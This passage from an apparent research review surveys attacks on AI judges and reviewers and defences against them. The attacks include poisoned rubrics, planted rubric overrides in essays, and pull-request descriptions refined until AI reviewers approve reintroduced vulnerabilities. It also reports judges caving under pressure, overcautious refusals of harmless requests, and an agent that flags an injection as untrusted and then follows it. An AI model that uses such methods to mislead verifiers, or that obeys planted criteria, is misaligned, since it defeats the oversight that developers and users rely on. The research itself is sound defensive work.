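The attack imitates how developers normally improve a rubric, by showing a language model some of the judge's mistakes and asking for a better version. The researchers supplied real mistakes from the benchmark. They also supplied cases from the target that the judge had got right, but labelled them as mistakes. The model had no way to distinguish the false mistakes from the real ones, so it rewrote the rubric to correct both. After several rounds, the researchers discarded any rubric that scored below the original on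 a held-out part of the benchmark, and kept the one that did the most damage on the target.

They did this for four pairs of datasets, two about helpfulness and two about harmlessness. The table shows the accuracy of the judge, Qwen3-14B, before and after the edits, where guessing would score 50%.

| Pair | Benchmark, before and after | Target, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
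| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

In the worst case, the benchmark score rose by 2 points while a fairly accurate judge came to do little better than guessing on the target. The same edited rubric also cut target accuracy for models it was not designed for, from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

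Reading the rubrics would probably not have exposed the problem. In blind comparisons, both language models and people generally preferred the edited versions to the originals, although each made only 30 comparisons per pair. The edited rubrics still name helpfulness or harmlessness as the goal, but they change what counts towards it. One favoured shorter answers, so the judge preferred a minimal reply that left out useful information. Another treated not engaging with a request as the safest response, which favoured refusals even when the request was harmless. The changes may have looked like improvements because brevity and caution are both reasonable to value.

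Some drift happens without an attacker. Rubrics that the researchers generated without performance feedback also lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on all four targets, by 2 to 5 points. The deliberate search made the loss larger in every case, but a developer could not infer from a small fall alone that anyone had tampered with the rubric.

The usual precautions helped unevenly. A majority vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, as one would expect when all three take their criteria from the same text. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark reduced the loss on Ultra-Real from 9.5 points to 4.3, but did not reduce the 27.9-point loss on SafeRLHF-RMB.

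The damage can also spread to other models. The researchers trained some models on choices the judge made with the original rubric and others on choices it made with the edited one. A separate language model compared their answers and preferred those from the edited-rubric models in only 24% to 43% of comparisons. The share was below half even on benchmark material, where the judge's own score had held up. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that restoring the original rubric afterwards does not remove the bias from models already trained on the judge's choices.

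### False updates in students' answers

A student can try to replace an AI grader's criteria by writing in an answer that the rubric has changed. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested this on essays from a trial of Estonia's national exams. They added one sentence to each of 100 ninth-grade essays, claiming to override the grading instructions and demanding the highest score. GPT-4.1 then graded the essays on nine criteria worth 3 points each, using a prompt with no protection against injection. Every essay gained at least 2 points out of 27, the average gain was 6.43, and the largest was 16.

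The researchers say this was not a systematic analysis, and it covered only one model and one sentence. The sentence claimed authority over the rubric and dictated the result without giving the grader a new standard to apply, so it is closer to a hidden command to approve than to a false definition of a good essay.

A larger study has a similar limitation. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, used 30 questions in four subjects, with 100 real student answers to each. Their attacker is a student who has one chance to submit, has not seen the question or the rubric in advance, and must use the same added text for every question. They tested five graders and three methods:

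- Hand-written text, in five versions, one of which claimed to overwrite the rubric. The others substituted the question, supplied a false reference answer, replaced the grader's instructions or gave it a role to play.
- Text that another language model improved over several rounds, with only the scores as feedback.
- A set of 32 invented grading examples, in which answers received full marks whatever their quality.

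An attack counted as a success if it raised the score at all, and on average 56.9% did. The study gives no separate rate for false rubric updates, because that figure combines all three methods and the results for hand-written text combine its five versions.

The invented examples are closer to a change of criterion than most of the hand-written text. Real grading systems often include sample answers with their marks to show the grader how strict to be, and invented samples can teach it to be lenient without stating a rule or giving an order. Invented examples were the most effective method overall. The other two methods each succeeded less than 10% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it was still vulnerable to this one. The graders may have copied a run of full marks instead of learning a lower standard, since the experiment did not separate the two.

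Li and colleagues tested separate guard models that looked for injections before the grader saw the answer, and how well these models worked depended on the form of the attack. One of them, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the hand-written attacks but only 3% of the invented examples. Another, PIGuard, caught 94% and 78%, respectively. Even if the system could recover the proper score for every answer PIGuard flagged, the invented examples would still raise between 15% and 23% of scores, depending on the grader. Warnings in the grader's prompt were generally less effective, though they changed the scores of ordinary answers by less than 1%.

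A grading system needs different precautions against false updates and edited rubrics. A grader would be safe from a student's false update, which affects one answer, if it ignored all claims about the rubric in students' work. Rereading the rubric does not help when the rubric itself has been edited, and the edit affects every answer. It would be more useful to record who changed the rubric, and to compare verdicts under the old and new versions on the material the judge will actually grade, than to apply any filter to what students submit.

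### When new criteria make a new task

Liu and colleagues say their attack leaves the task intact, since the filter's instructions do not change and it still classifies emails as spam or not spam. But the formula from Al Masoud and colleagues includes both the instructions and the criteria in the judge's context. On that view, a filter given a new definition of spam is doing a different task, even though the task's name is the same.

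However, a new criterion should not always count as a new task. An instruction to detect spam leaves many details unspecified, and a filter has to decide some of them for each email. If every such decision created a new task, two runs of the same filter could count as different tasks even if neither was attacked.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an agent behaved safely under a written policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should leave the verdicts the same, while relaxing the policy should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe, roughly in proportion to how much it was relaxed. A verdict that changes after rewording alone is therefore the judge's mistake, but one that changes after the policy's threshold shifts may be correct under the new policy.

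By the same reasoning, new criteria create a new task if they reverse a verdict that the original task statement already settled. A fraudulent invoice is spam on any ordinary reading of the word, so a rule that lets it through because it contains no link changes the task. A newsletter that the recipient signed up for and forgot is less clear. A rule about such newsletters fills a gap, and whether the filter should accept the rule depends on who wrote it, much as it does when a buyer cites a refund policy to an agent.

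By this test, the Criteria Attack is task redefinition, at least for clear cases of spam. Rubric drift is harder to classify. If an edited rubric rewards refusals more than the old one did, the judge has a new task and may be doing it well, but if the edits changed only the wording, the lost accuracy is the judge's own error. The fall in agreement with human choices could result from either, although Ding and colleagues favour the view that the edits changed how the judge weighs its criteria.

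A defence that checks only the stated goal will miss both changes, because the filter is still classifying spam and the judge is still assessing helpfulness. To detect them, it would have to compare the criteria the verifier used with the ones its principal set. The graders' explanations may help with this, because Li and colleagues found that successfully attacked graders often mentioned following an updated instruction. But a model that has adopted a planted criterion may list it as common sense, and if the task statement is only the word "spam", it contains no specific criteria for comparison.

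Writing the criteria out in full provides text for the comparison, but a verifier may not apply what its principal has written. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for medical conversations and left the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that did not, the verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

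Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the contrasting answers, with some manual checking, so flaws in the test material may explain part of the failure. The judge is also much weaker than current models. Even so, a judge like this one might be hard to mislead with planted criteria only because criteria have so little effect on its verdicts. Restating the principal's own criteria would then do little to improve those verdicts.

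## Changing the verdict by changing how the work is described

An author can plant a definition of spam to control what a filter looks for. An author can also steer a verifier less directly, without mentioning its instructions, by describing the work in a way that suggests what kind of check it needs. If a programmer calls a change a cleanup, the natural check is whether the program still behaves as it did before. If the same change is described as routine output from an automated tool, a reviewer may look only at the tests and formatting.

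Researchers have studied this most closely in code review. A programmer proposes a change to a shared project in a pull request, which contains the changed lines and the programmer's account of them. The account includes a title, a description, commit messages (notes saved with each step of the work) and comments in the code. Many projects now use language models to review pull requests. The account does not affect whether the code is vulnerable, so researchers can keep the code fixed, vary the account and see whether the model's verdict changes.

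### Detection with neutral and slanted prompts

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, first tested a simple version of the problem. They gave six models 497 source files from real projects, 247 with a known vulnerability and 250 with the fix. Each model saw every file with five prompts. One was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file was vulnerable, and two suggested or asserted that it was safe. The bias therefore came from the question, which an operator would write, rather than from an author's description.

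The table shows how many files each model flagged as vulnerable.

| Model | Neutral prompt: vulnerable files | Neutral prompt: fixed files | Prompt asserting safety: vulnerable files | Prompt asserting safety: fixed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
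| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

Asserting that the code was safe lowered vulnerability detection for every model, although the drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant. But most of the models had been flagging nearly every file, including the fixed ones. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost every file as vulnerable to flagging almost none. It could hardly distinguish vulnerable files from fixed ones with either prompt, so the wording mainly changed how readily it flagged files.

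The researchers also checked whether each alert on a vulnerable file identified the real vulnerability. With the neutral prompt, 54.0% of Opus 4.5's alerts and 42.4% of Sonnet 4.5's were correct. With the prompt asserting safety, the figures rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying these by the detection rates shows that Opus found the real vulnerability in about 52% of the files with the neutral prompt and 55% with the prompt asserting safety, while Sonnet found it in 41% and 44%. For these two models, the alerts that disappeared were mostly wrong. GPT-4o-mini found only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities with the prompt asserting safety.

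### Descriptions refined against a reviewer

An outside contributor cannot usually edit the reviewer's prompt, so the researchers next put the slant in the pull request. They reintroduced 33 publicly known vulnerabilities from 20 projects by reversing the fixes. Claude Code, a general coding agent, reviewed 17 of these changes, and CodeRabbit, a specialised review service, reviewed the other 16.

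When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three approvals to a fault in its software. They then added stock claims about the author's expertise, the correctness of the code or the purpose of the change, in every combination. Of the 264 resulting pull requests, only one was approved where the same change had been rejected with the plain description, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews. A claim could also turn an approval into a rejection. Claude Code approved one change with the plain description, but rejected it when the description claimed to add a protection that the code removed.

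Arguments written for the particular change worked far better. A language model drafted a description and, if the reviewer rejected the change, revised the description to answer the reviewer's objections. With the first drafts, Claude Code approved 8 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit approved 7 of 16. After up to ten revisions, the totals were 17 and 15. These approvals held in 76% of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66% by CodeRabbit. The one change that was never approved contained a dangerous function call, which CodeRabbit flagged under every description.

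Two further experiments ruled out luck as the main explanation. When the researchers resubmitted the rejected changes ten times each with the plain description, Claude Code approved 4% of the submissions and CodeRabbit 8%. They also generated ten fresh drafts for each change that had needed revision, without showing the drafting model any objections. Claude Code approved 14% of those drafts and CodeRabbit 4%, but neither tool approved any draft in all five repeats.

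Most of the successful arguments that the researchers describe were false claims about the code. One description included a mathematical "proof" that the restored vulnerability could not expose data, and the reviewer scored the change 10 out of 10 for security. That reviewer was still assessing security but got the answer wrong. Another description came closer to task redefinition. It contained the argument that a broken protection is worse than none because it gives false confidence. A reviewer that accepts this principle has a new standard for deciding when someone may remove a protection.

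As a remedy, they tested hiding the author's account of the change from the reviewer. Hiding only the description cut approvals from 17 to 5 for Claude Code and from 15 to 11 for CodeRabbit. Also hiding the commit messages and code comments cut approvals to 1 and 3, respectively, the same changes that the reviewers had approved with the plain description. For CodeRabbit, leaving either the commit messages or the comments visible let one more change through, so all three had to be hidden.

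This remedy should work against both false claims and attempts to narrow the review, because the reviewer sees neither. But every change in the test was malicious, so the results do not show how much the remedy would harm reviews of honest changes, where the description often explains something that the code does not. The remedy also removes a useful clue, since Claude Code had caught some of the stock claims by noticing that the stated purpose contradicted the code.

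### Narrowing the review or lying about the code

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) compared many more kinds of description. They reversed 150 real security fixes and had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write descriptions for each in 15 styles, producing 2,250 pull requests. The reviewers could read any file and search the code. They were instructed to review the pull request and approve or reject it, with no mention of security. This left them to decide almost entirely for themselves what standard to apply, whereas at least one project in the earlier study had explicitly told its reviewer to check for vulnerabilities.

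To save money and focus on difficult cases, the researchers discarded every pull request that two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, both rejected. They then tested eight models, including those two, on the remaining 1,062.

Melo and colleagues group the styles mainly by how easily a reviewer could check their claims. The table groups some styles differently, by whether they narrow the review, make false claims about the code or apply pressure. "Weaker reviewers" are the five models other than Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.

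| What the description does | How it presents the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows the review | As carrying out a decision that the team has already approved | Rejection rates fell below 35% among weaker reviewers |
| Narrows the review | As routine output from an automated agent | Often fooled Grok Code Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, but had little effect on Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 |
| Lies about the code | As a fix for a bug that users have noticed | Rejection rates fell below 40% among weaker reviewers |
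| Lies about the code | As a cleanup or a security improvement | Weaker reviewers still rejected about half |
| Applies pressure | As urgent because customers are suffering an outage | Grok Code Fast rejected 10%, DeepSeek V4-Flash 80% |

The claim of prior approval is the closest to task redefinition. It implies that the decision has already been made and the reviewer only needs to check whether the code carries it out. It was the most effective style against GLM-5, which rejected more than 80% of the same code changes when they were described in other ways. In one pair of reviews, the reviewer first warned that a change removed critical security checks, then wrote that the same code "correctly applies the review feedback". The second statement could well be true, but it doesn't address whether the change is secure.

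The invented bug fix also did very well, so narrowing the review was not reliably more effective than lying about the code. Melo and colleagues offer a better explanation for the ranking, that reviewers tend to accept claims they cannot check. When a description mentioned new tests, GPT-5.4-nano often detected that the change contained none, but it had no comparable way to check a reference to an earlier discussion. The changed lines can also contradict the labels "cleanup" and "security improvement", which helps explain why those labels worked poorly.

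There is some direct evidence that descriptions affect which checks a reviewer makes. GPT-5.4-nano checked the list of changed files about three times as often when the description listed many harmless edits as when the same change came with a ready-made security analysis. A reviewer that skips a check because the description says someone has already done it has let the description narrow its task, even if nobody mentioned its instructions.

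The benchmark has no neutral description to compare with the 15 styles. One style comes close, with a sentence or two of bland maintenance language, but the researchers also describe it as presenting passing tests as proof of safety. The discarded cases also make Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano look worse than they would on the full set, and leave a different selection of code changes for each style. The least persuasive styles probably kept only the vulnerabilities hardest to spot, so the true differences between styles may be larger than measured.

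Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the pull requests in every style of description. Opus 4.7 also flagged the submission as an apparent deliberate attack in about a quarter of its reviews. But each description was fixed in advance, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that reviewers able to resist fixed text could still be fooled by text that an attacker had revised to defeat them. The rejection rates are therefore weak evidence that these models would resist an adaptive attack.

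Melo and colleagues propose that reviewers first list the claims in a pull request and then check each one against the code, the project's history or outside evidence, but they did not test this. It should help with false claims about the code, but it would not stop every attempt to narrow the review. For example, if a pull request truthfully says that an automated agent wrote the change, that claim would pass the check and could still lead the reviewer to look only at the tests.

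### Judging a statement or a speaker

A verdict can also depend on how the work is described when nobody is attacking the verifier. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. In one version, the model saw an answer presented as a statement and was asked "Is this statement correct?" In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the same answer, and the model had to say whether Speaker 2 was correct.

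The table shows accuracy for each version, with the statement first and the speaker second.

| Model | True answers | False answers | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 60.2% → 75.1% | 80.3% → 67.3% | +1.0 points |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% → 75.4% | 90.4% → 78.5% | +3.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% → 84.4% | 75.9% → 64.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 79.7% → 77.8% | 0 |
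| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% → 25.7% | 83.5% → 85.5% | −1.8 points |

GPT-4o Mini, Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B agreed more often when asked about a speaker than when asked about a statement, whether the answer was right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B agreed less often, and Llama 3.2 3B barely changed. Rabbani and colleagues report an average performance change of 9.24%, which is the average size of the ten changes in the table's middle columns, in percentage points and ignoring direction. The models did not become 9.24% less accurate, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

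A larger follow-up by Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, introduced a score that keeps the direction:

score = (change in accuracy on correct speakers) − (change in accuracy on incorrect speakers)

A positive score means that the model agrees more with speakers than with statements, and a negative score means the reverse. For the earlier results, the formula gives about +28 for GPT-4o Mini and −8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The follow-up tested four models on 3,244 items. GPT-4o scored −1.1 overall, but −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on personal disputes from Reddit. Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest overall score, +33.8.

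The researchers tried four remedies on Qwen-2.5-7B. Changes to the prompt lowered its score by 10 to 23 points without making it more accurate. Training it on examples of correct judgements lowered the score by 24 points and raised its accuracy on speakers by 22. But the remedies often made the model too sceptical of speakers.

The two versions are equivalent in principle, since a speaker is correct exactly when what they say is true. But some of the models' explanations suggest that they applied different standards. For a claim about secret bunkers under Denver Airport, a model required confirmed evidence when it judged the statement, but accepted the existence of theories and speculation when it judged the speaker. This resembles a changed criterion, although nobody supplied one. In the follow-up, an analysis of 2,414 reversed verdicts attributed 27% to models validating people's feelings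 instead of assessing facts, and another 30% to reasoning that contradicted the model's earlier conclusion without applying a new standard.

The wording may also account for some of the difference. The statements in the earlier study took the form "The correct answer to [question] is [answer]", while the speakers just gave the answer. A strict judge could reject a true answer because it is not *the* correct one, which might partly explain why the models accepted so few true statements.

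Changing even one word can bias a model's verdict. Farzi, Dietz and Carton replaced one person's username with "Me" in records of online conversations, then asked four models whether anyone had made a personal attack, who had made it and who was to blame. The models tended to favour whoever appeared as "Me", especially on the more subjective questions.

### Verdicts that change under pressure alone

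A changed verdict does not prove that the verifier applied a different task. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, shows how easily verdicts change when the task stays the same. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether text was toxic or whether a person had written it. After each model gave a verdict, the researchers repeated the request or challenged the verdict.

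Repeating the request, adding random characters to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The scripted challenges expressed doubt, gave a counterargument, cited an expert or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, but none proposed a different task. Over ten turns, the claim about the three reviewers changed 25% to 71% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the task. A second model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed 62% to 91% across all the tasks. That model may sometimes have argued about what should count as toxic or unsafe, so the scripted challenges are a better control for task redefinition.

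When judges changed their verdicts under pressure, most of the changes were for the worse. Where the correct answer was known, the share was 56% to 63% under scripted challenges and 70% under adaptive persuasion.

These rates can't be subtracted from the code-review results as a baseline, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline items and did not test code review. On an ordinary sample for one task, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The pressure also came after the judge had given a verdict, whereas a pull request's description arrives with the code.

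Added text can change a model's answers even without social pressure. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions. They then asked each question again after inserting different kinds of text, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Text added before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
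|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Repeated claims that the answer is an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Repeated claims that the answer is a particular wrong option | 66.5% |
| The same wrong claims, attributed to a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The expert panel had an effect of 13 percentage points when compared with the same claims and no speaker. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have wrongly credited the experts with 69 points. A study of task redefinition needs equally close comparisons, because a description that narrows the task also adds text, often makes claims about the work and may imply that someone wants the work approved.

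### Isolating the effect of a changed task

The basic method is to keep the candidate and the verifier's instructions fixed while changing one feature of the description at a time. A study would need at least these five conditions, each with repeated runs:

- a plain description
- neutral text of the same length as the attack
- pressure to approve that says nothing about the work or the task
- a false claim about the work that leaves the task alone
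- a narrower account of the task, with no pressure and no false claim about the work

More approvals in the last condition than in the others would be evidence for redefinition but would not prove it. The narrower account might make the verifier less careful, so that it approves more candidates of every kind. To separate these explanations, the researchers would also have to vary the candidate.

In the private-records example, q is to protect the records and q′ is to make the 12 tests pass. Suppose the verifier reviews three patches. The first protects only the record page and passes all the tests. The second does nothing useful and fails them. The third protects every route to the records but fails one test, which checks for the old wording of an error message. The author says only that the job was to make the tests pass, and leaves the verifier to run them.

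| Patch | Meets q | Meets q′ | Approvals if the verifier is under pressure or less careful | Approvals if it has adopted q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects only the record page | No | Yes | Rise | Rise |
| Does nothing useful | No | No | Rise | Stay low |
| Protects every route | Yes | No | Rise or stay high | Fall |

The first patch cannot distinguish the explanations, and it is the kind of candidate that attack studies normally use. The third is the most informative, because pressure to approve should not make a verifier reject good work, but a switch to q′ should. For the first two patches, the effect of redefinition can be estimated as a difference between differences:

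[A(narrow, page only) − A(plain, page only)] − [A(narrow, useless) − A(plain, useless)]

A(d, y) is the approval rate for patch y with description d. If the narrower description only made the verifier more lenient, approvals of both patches would tend to rise and the result would be near zero. A ceiling or floor in the approval rates could distort this result, for instance if the verifier rejected the useless patch every time under any description. The result for the third patch is therefore an important check.

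Researchers could also give the verifier q′ as its real task and record its verdicts on all three patches. If the author's description produced nearly the same pattern of verdicts, it would be hard to attribute them to pressure or added text. Kim and Khashabi (2025) used a related design in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They gave a model the same challenge to its answer either as a user's reply or as one of two answers to judge side by side, so any difference had to come from the presentation.

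A record of the verifier's actions would help show whether the description influenced it. If the verifier requests the download link when given the plain description but not the narrower one, the description has changed the scope of its check. Its explanation is less reliable, because Hu and Qu found that models usually justified their changed answers with points about the question and did not mention the inserted text.

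The code-review studies meet only some of these conditions. Alexopoulos and colleagues used a plain description and repeated their reviews, so they can show that the content of the refined descriptions mattered. But those descriptions mixed false claims, arguments about standards and a strong case for approval, and the reviewer should have rejected every change. Melo and colleagues separated the styles more carefully, but included no plain description and no good changes. Their results for prior approval fit task redefinition and a reviewer that trusts whatever it cannot check equally well.

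## Comparing each step with the original request

If a description can narrow what a verifier checks, an obvious defence is to keep the verifier on its original task. Developers can restate the task just before the verifier answers, compare each of its steps with the task as it works, or test from outside whether it is still doing its assigned job. Researchers have tried these defences mostly on chatbots and agents, so applying the results to verifiers takes some inference.

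### Restating the task

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that should answer questions within their role and refuse the rest. The researchers wrote system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) for 21 roles, such as scheduling medical appointments. For the off-topic questions, they took 3,351 items from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They also had a language model disguise each item to suit the role, for example by turning an exercise in fractions into a transaction in a compliance audit. Llama-3.3-70B refused 70% of the plain off-topic questions but only 4% of the disguised ones.

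The researchers then added an instruction after the user's question. For query grounding, they told the model to rewrite the question in its shortest form before answering, which should remove the disguise. For system-prompt grounding, they told it to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. The table gives the results in English with no grounding, query grounding and system-prompt grounding, in that order.

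| Model | Disguised questions refused | Valid questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 4.2% → 37.1% → 85.4% | 99.6% → 91.4% → 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 24.0% → 73.3% → 96.8% | 84.6% → 88.6% → 86.2% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 27.8% → 75.1% → 80.0% | 95.1% → 90.8% → 84.4% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 18.2% → 19.5% → 69.3% | 73.7% → 92.7% → 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 63.4% → 74.5% → 73.4% | 99.1% → 98.4% → 98.2% |
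| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.3% → 70.6% → 93.8% | 96.7% → 81.9% → 56.6% |

With system-prompt grounding, Llama-3.3 refused far more disguised questions but hardly any more valid ones. Gemma-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused far more disguised questions, but they refused many valid ones too. The effect varied by language. In Hindi, Mistral (24B) answered 67% of valid questions without the grounding and 19% with it.

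This is weak evidence about attacks on verifiers because nobody adapted the disguises to get past the grounding instructions. The disguised questions were also all off topic, whereas a planted criterion concerns the verifier's own task. Liu and colleagues found that reminders of a spam filter's instructions hardly weakened their Criteria Attack.

The two instructions would also have to change for a verifier. A verifier cannot forget the candidate it has to judge. The problem with query grounding is that it restates the untrusted text. An accurate summary of the report about the 12 tests would still include the claim that the job was to make them pass. A restatement can correct the verifier only if it comes from the task statement.

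### Checking each instruction with Task Shield

Restating the task relies on the model to detect any conflict by itself. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate check on every step an agent takes.

Task Shield uses a language model to read each message in the agent's conversation. It first extracts the user's goals from the user's own messages. It then reads the agent's messages and the output of the agent's tools, such as web pages and emails, and extracts anything that could act as an instruction. This includes the tool calls that the agent plans to make. The model scores how much each instruction contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, and the program adds up the scores:

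C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

Here e is the instruction, t₁ to tₙ are the user's goals, and c is how much the instruction contributes to one goal. Task Shield treats an instruction as misaligned if its total contribution to these goals is zero.

A step can contribute to the request indirectly. If the user asks the agent to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are available should score highly, even though it doesn't book one, because the agent needs the information. If the user asks the agent to share a budget but doesn't say where it is, searching recent files should get a medium score, because it is a reasonable attempt that may fail.

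When the agent proposes a misaligned tool call, Task Shield blocks the call and sends the agent feedback that identifies the problem and repeats the user's goals, so the agent can revise its plan. When a tool's output contains a misaligned instruction, the agent still receives the output, but with a warning attached.

Comparing each step with the original request can catch instructions that a filter for harmful text would miss. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how to prepare a single dish from a menu, and the menu's footer tells the assistant to describe every dish and itemise the costs. This instruction is harmless in itself, but following it would not help with the user's request.

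Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the checker. Without a defence, the strongest of three attacks succeeded in 47.69% of cases, and the agent completed 50.08% of the users' tasks while under attack. With Task Shield, attack success fell to 2.07% and the agent completed 69.79% of the tasks. Repeating the user's request instead reduced attack success only to 27.82%.

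These were strong results for 2024, but the attacks used fixed text that was not tailored to Task Shield. The researchers acknowledge that an adaptive attack could exploit the language model that extracts and scores the instructions. Good results on AgentDojo also may not carry over to other settings. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more dynamic tasks, compared five defences on both benchmarks. Meta-SecAlign completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn, where attacks also succeeded more than four times as often. Most of the defences that used GPT-4o kept attack success very low on AgentDyn, but they did so by blocking too much legitimate work.

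### Training an agent to make the comparison

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained the agent to compare its own steps with the task. Their method, RETA, has the agent write out its reasoning after each tool output and before its next action. The reasoning should do two things:

- identify anything in the latest output that tries to redirect the agent away from the user's task
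- confirm that the next tool calls follow from the user's task alone, and do not depend on instructions in the retrieved data

Because an attacker can keep rewording an injection but cannot change the user's request, He et al. expect the request to be a more stable reference than any learned idea of what an injection looks like.

The training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model learns to write injections that work on the undefended agent. It gets an extra reward for using strategies that earlier attacks did not use, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one strategy. When the researchers trained an agent on attacks generated without this extra reward, the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In the second stage, the agent trains against the collected injections. It gets rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, completing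 the user's task and writing reasoning that covers both points above.

The researchers then ran six adaptive attacks, which revised their text after seeing how the defended agent behaved. For each of two small models, they chose 40 AgentDojo cases in which the undefended agent was vulnerable. The averages in this table therefore cover 240 attacked cases per model.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
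|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| | RETA | 2.92% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 14.2% | 47.1% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 5.00% | 47.9% |
| | RETA | 3.75% | 49.2% |

On Qwen3-4B, RETA let through 7 attacks and Meta-SecAlign 30, but the agent with RETA completed fewer of the users' tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B the counts were 9 and 12, too close to show that either defence is better. Some of the six attack methods must have been fairly weak, since together they rarely succeeded even against the undefended Llama model. Genetic Search, the method that did best against RETA, is a harder test. It succeeded in 57.5% of cases on the undefended Qwen3-4B and 7.5% with RETA.

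Comparing each action with the task accounts for only part of this improvement. In a simpler form of training, adding this reasoning reduced Genetic Search's success rate from 40.0% to 27.5%. The full method also relied on more varied attacks and rewards for the outcome of the whole attempt.

He and colleagues also measured how much worse existing defences did once attackers could adapt. On Qwen3-4B, the best attack on each defence succeeded an average of 21.7% of the time with fixed text and 41.8% with adaptive methods. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones only on the 40 vulnerable cases, so easier targets may explain some of the rise.

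They did not include Task Shield among the defences they tested, so its resistance to these attacks is unknown. They criticise it for having no step that checks whether the next action follows from the user's task. This seems to conflict with the account by Jia and colleagues, who write that Task Shield checks every tool call and can block it.

In some of the attacks that still succeeded against RETA, the agent wrote that the injected task was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. The training rewarded good reasoning and good outcomes separately, without checking that each action followed from the reasoning before it. A verifier could likewise note that an author had narrowed the task and still approve the patch.

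In other cases, the agent refused to use retrieved data that the user's task required. RETA's second check may encourage this mistake, because some requests depend on instructions found elsewhere. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list. Paying the electricity bill does not follow from that request alone, but the user wants it paid if it is on the list. A verifier would face the same difficulty if its task statement told it to apply the rules in a separate document.

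### Asking for a secret value

Another approach, known-answer detection, uses a separate language model to screen untrusted text before the main model reads it. The system instructs the screening model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the model returns the string, the system treats the text as clean. Otherwise, the text probably contains another instruction that distracted the model.

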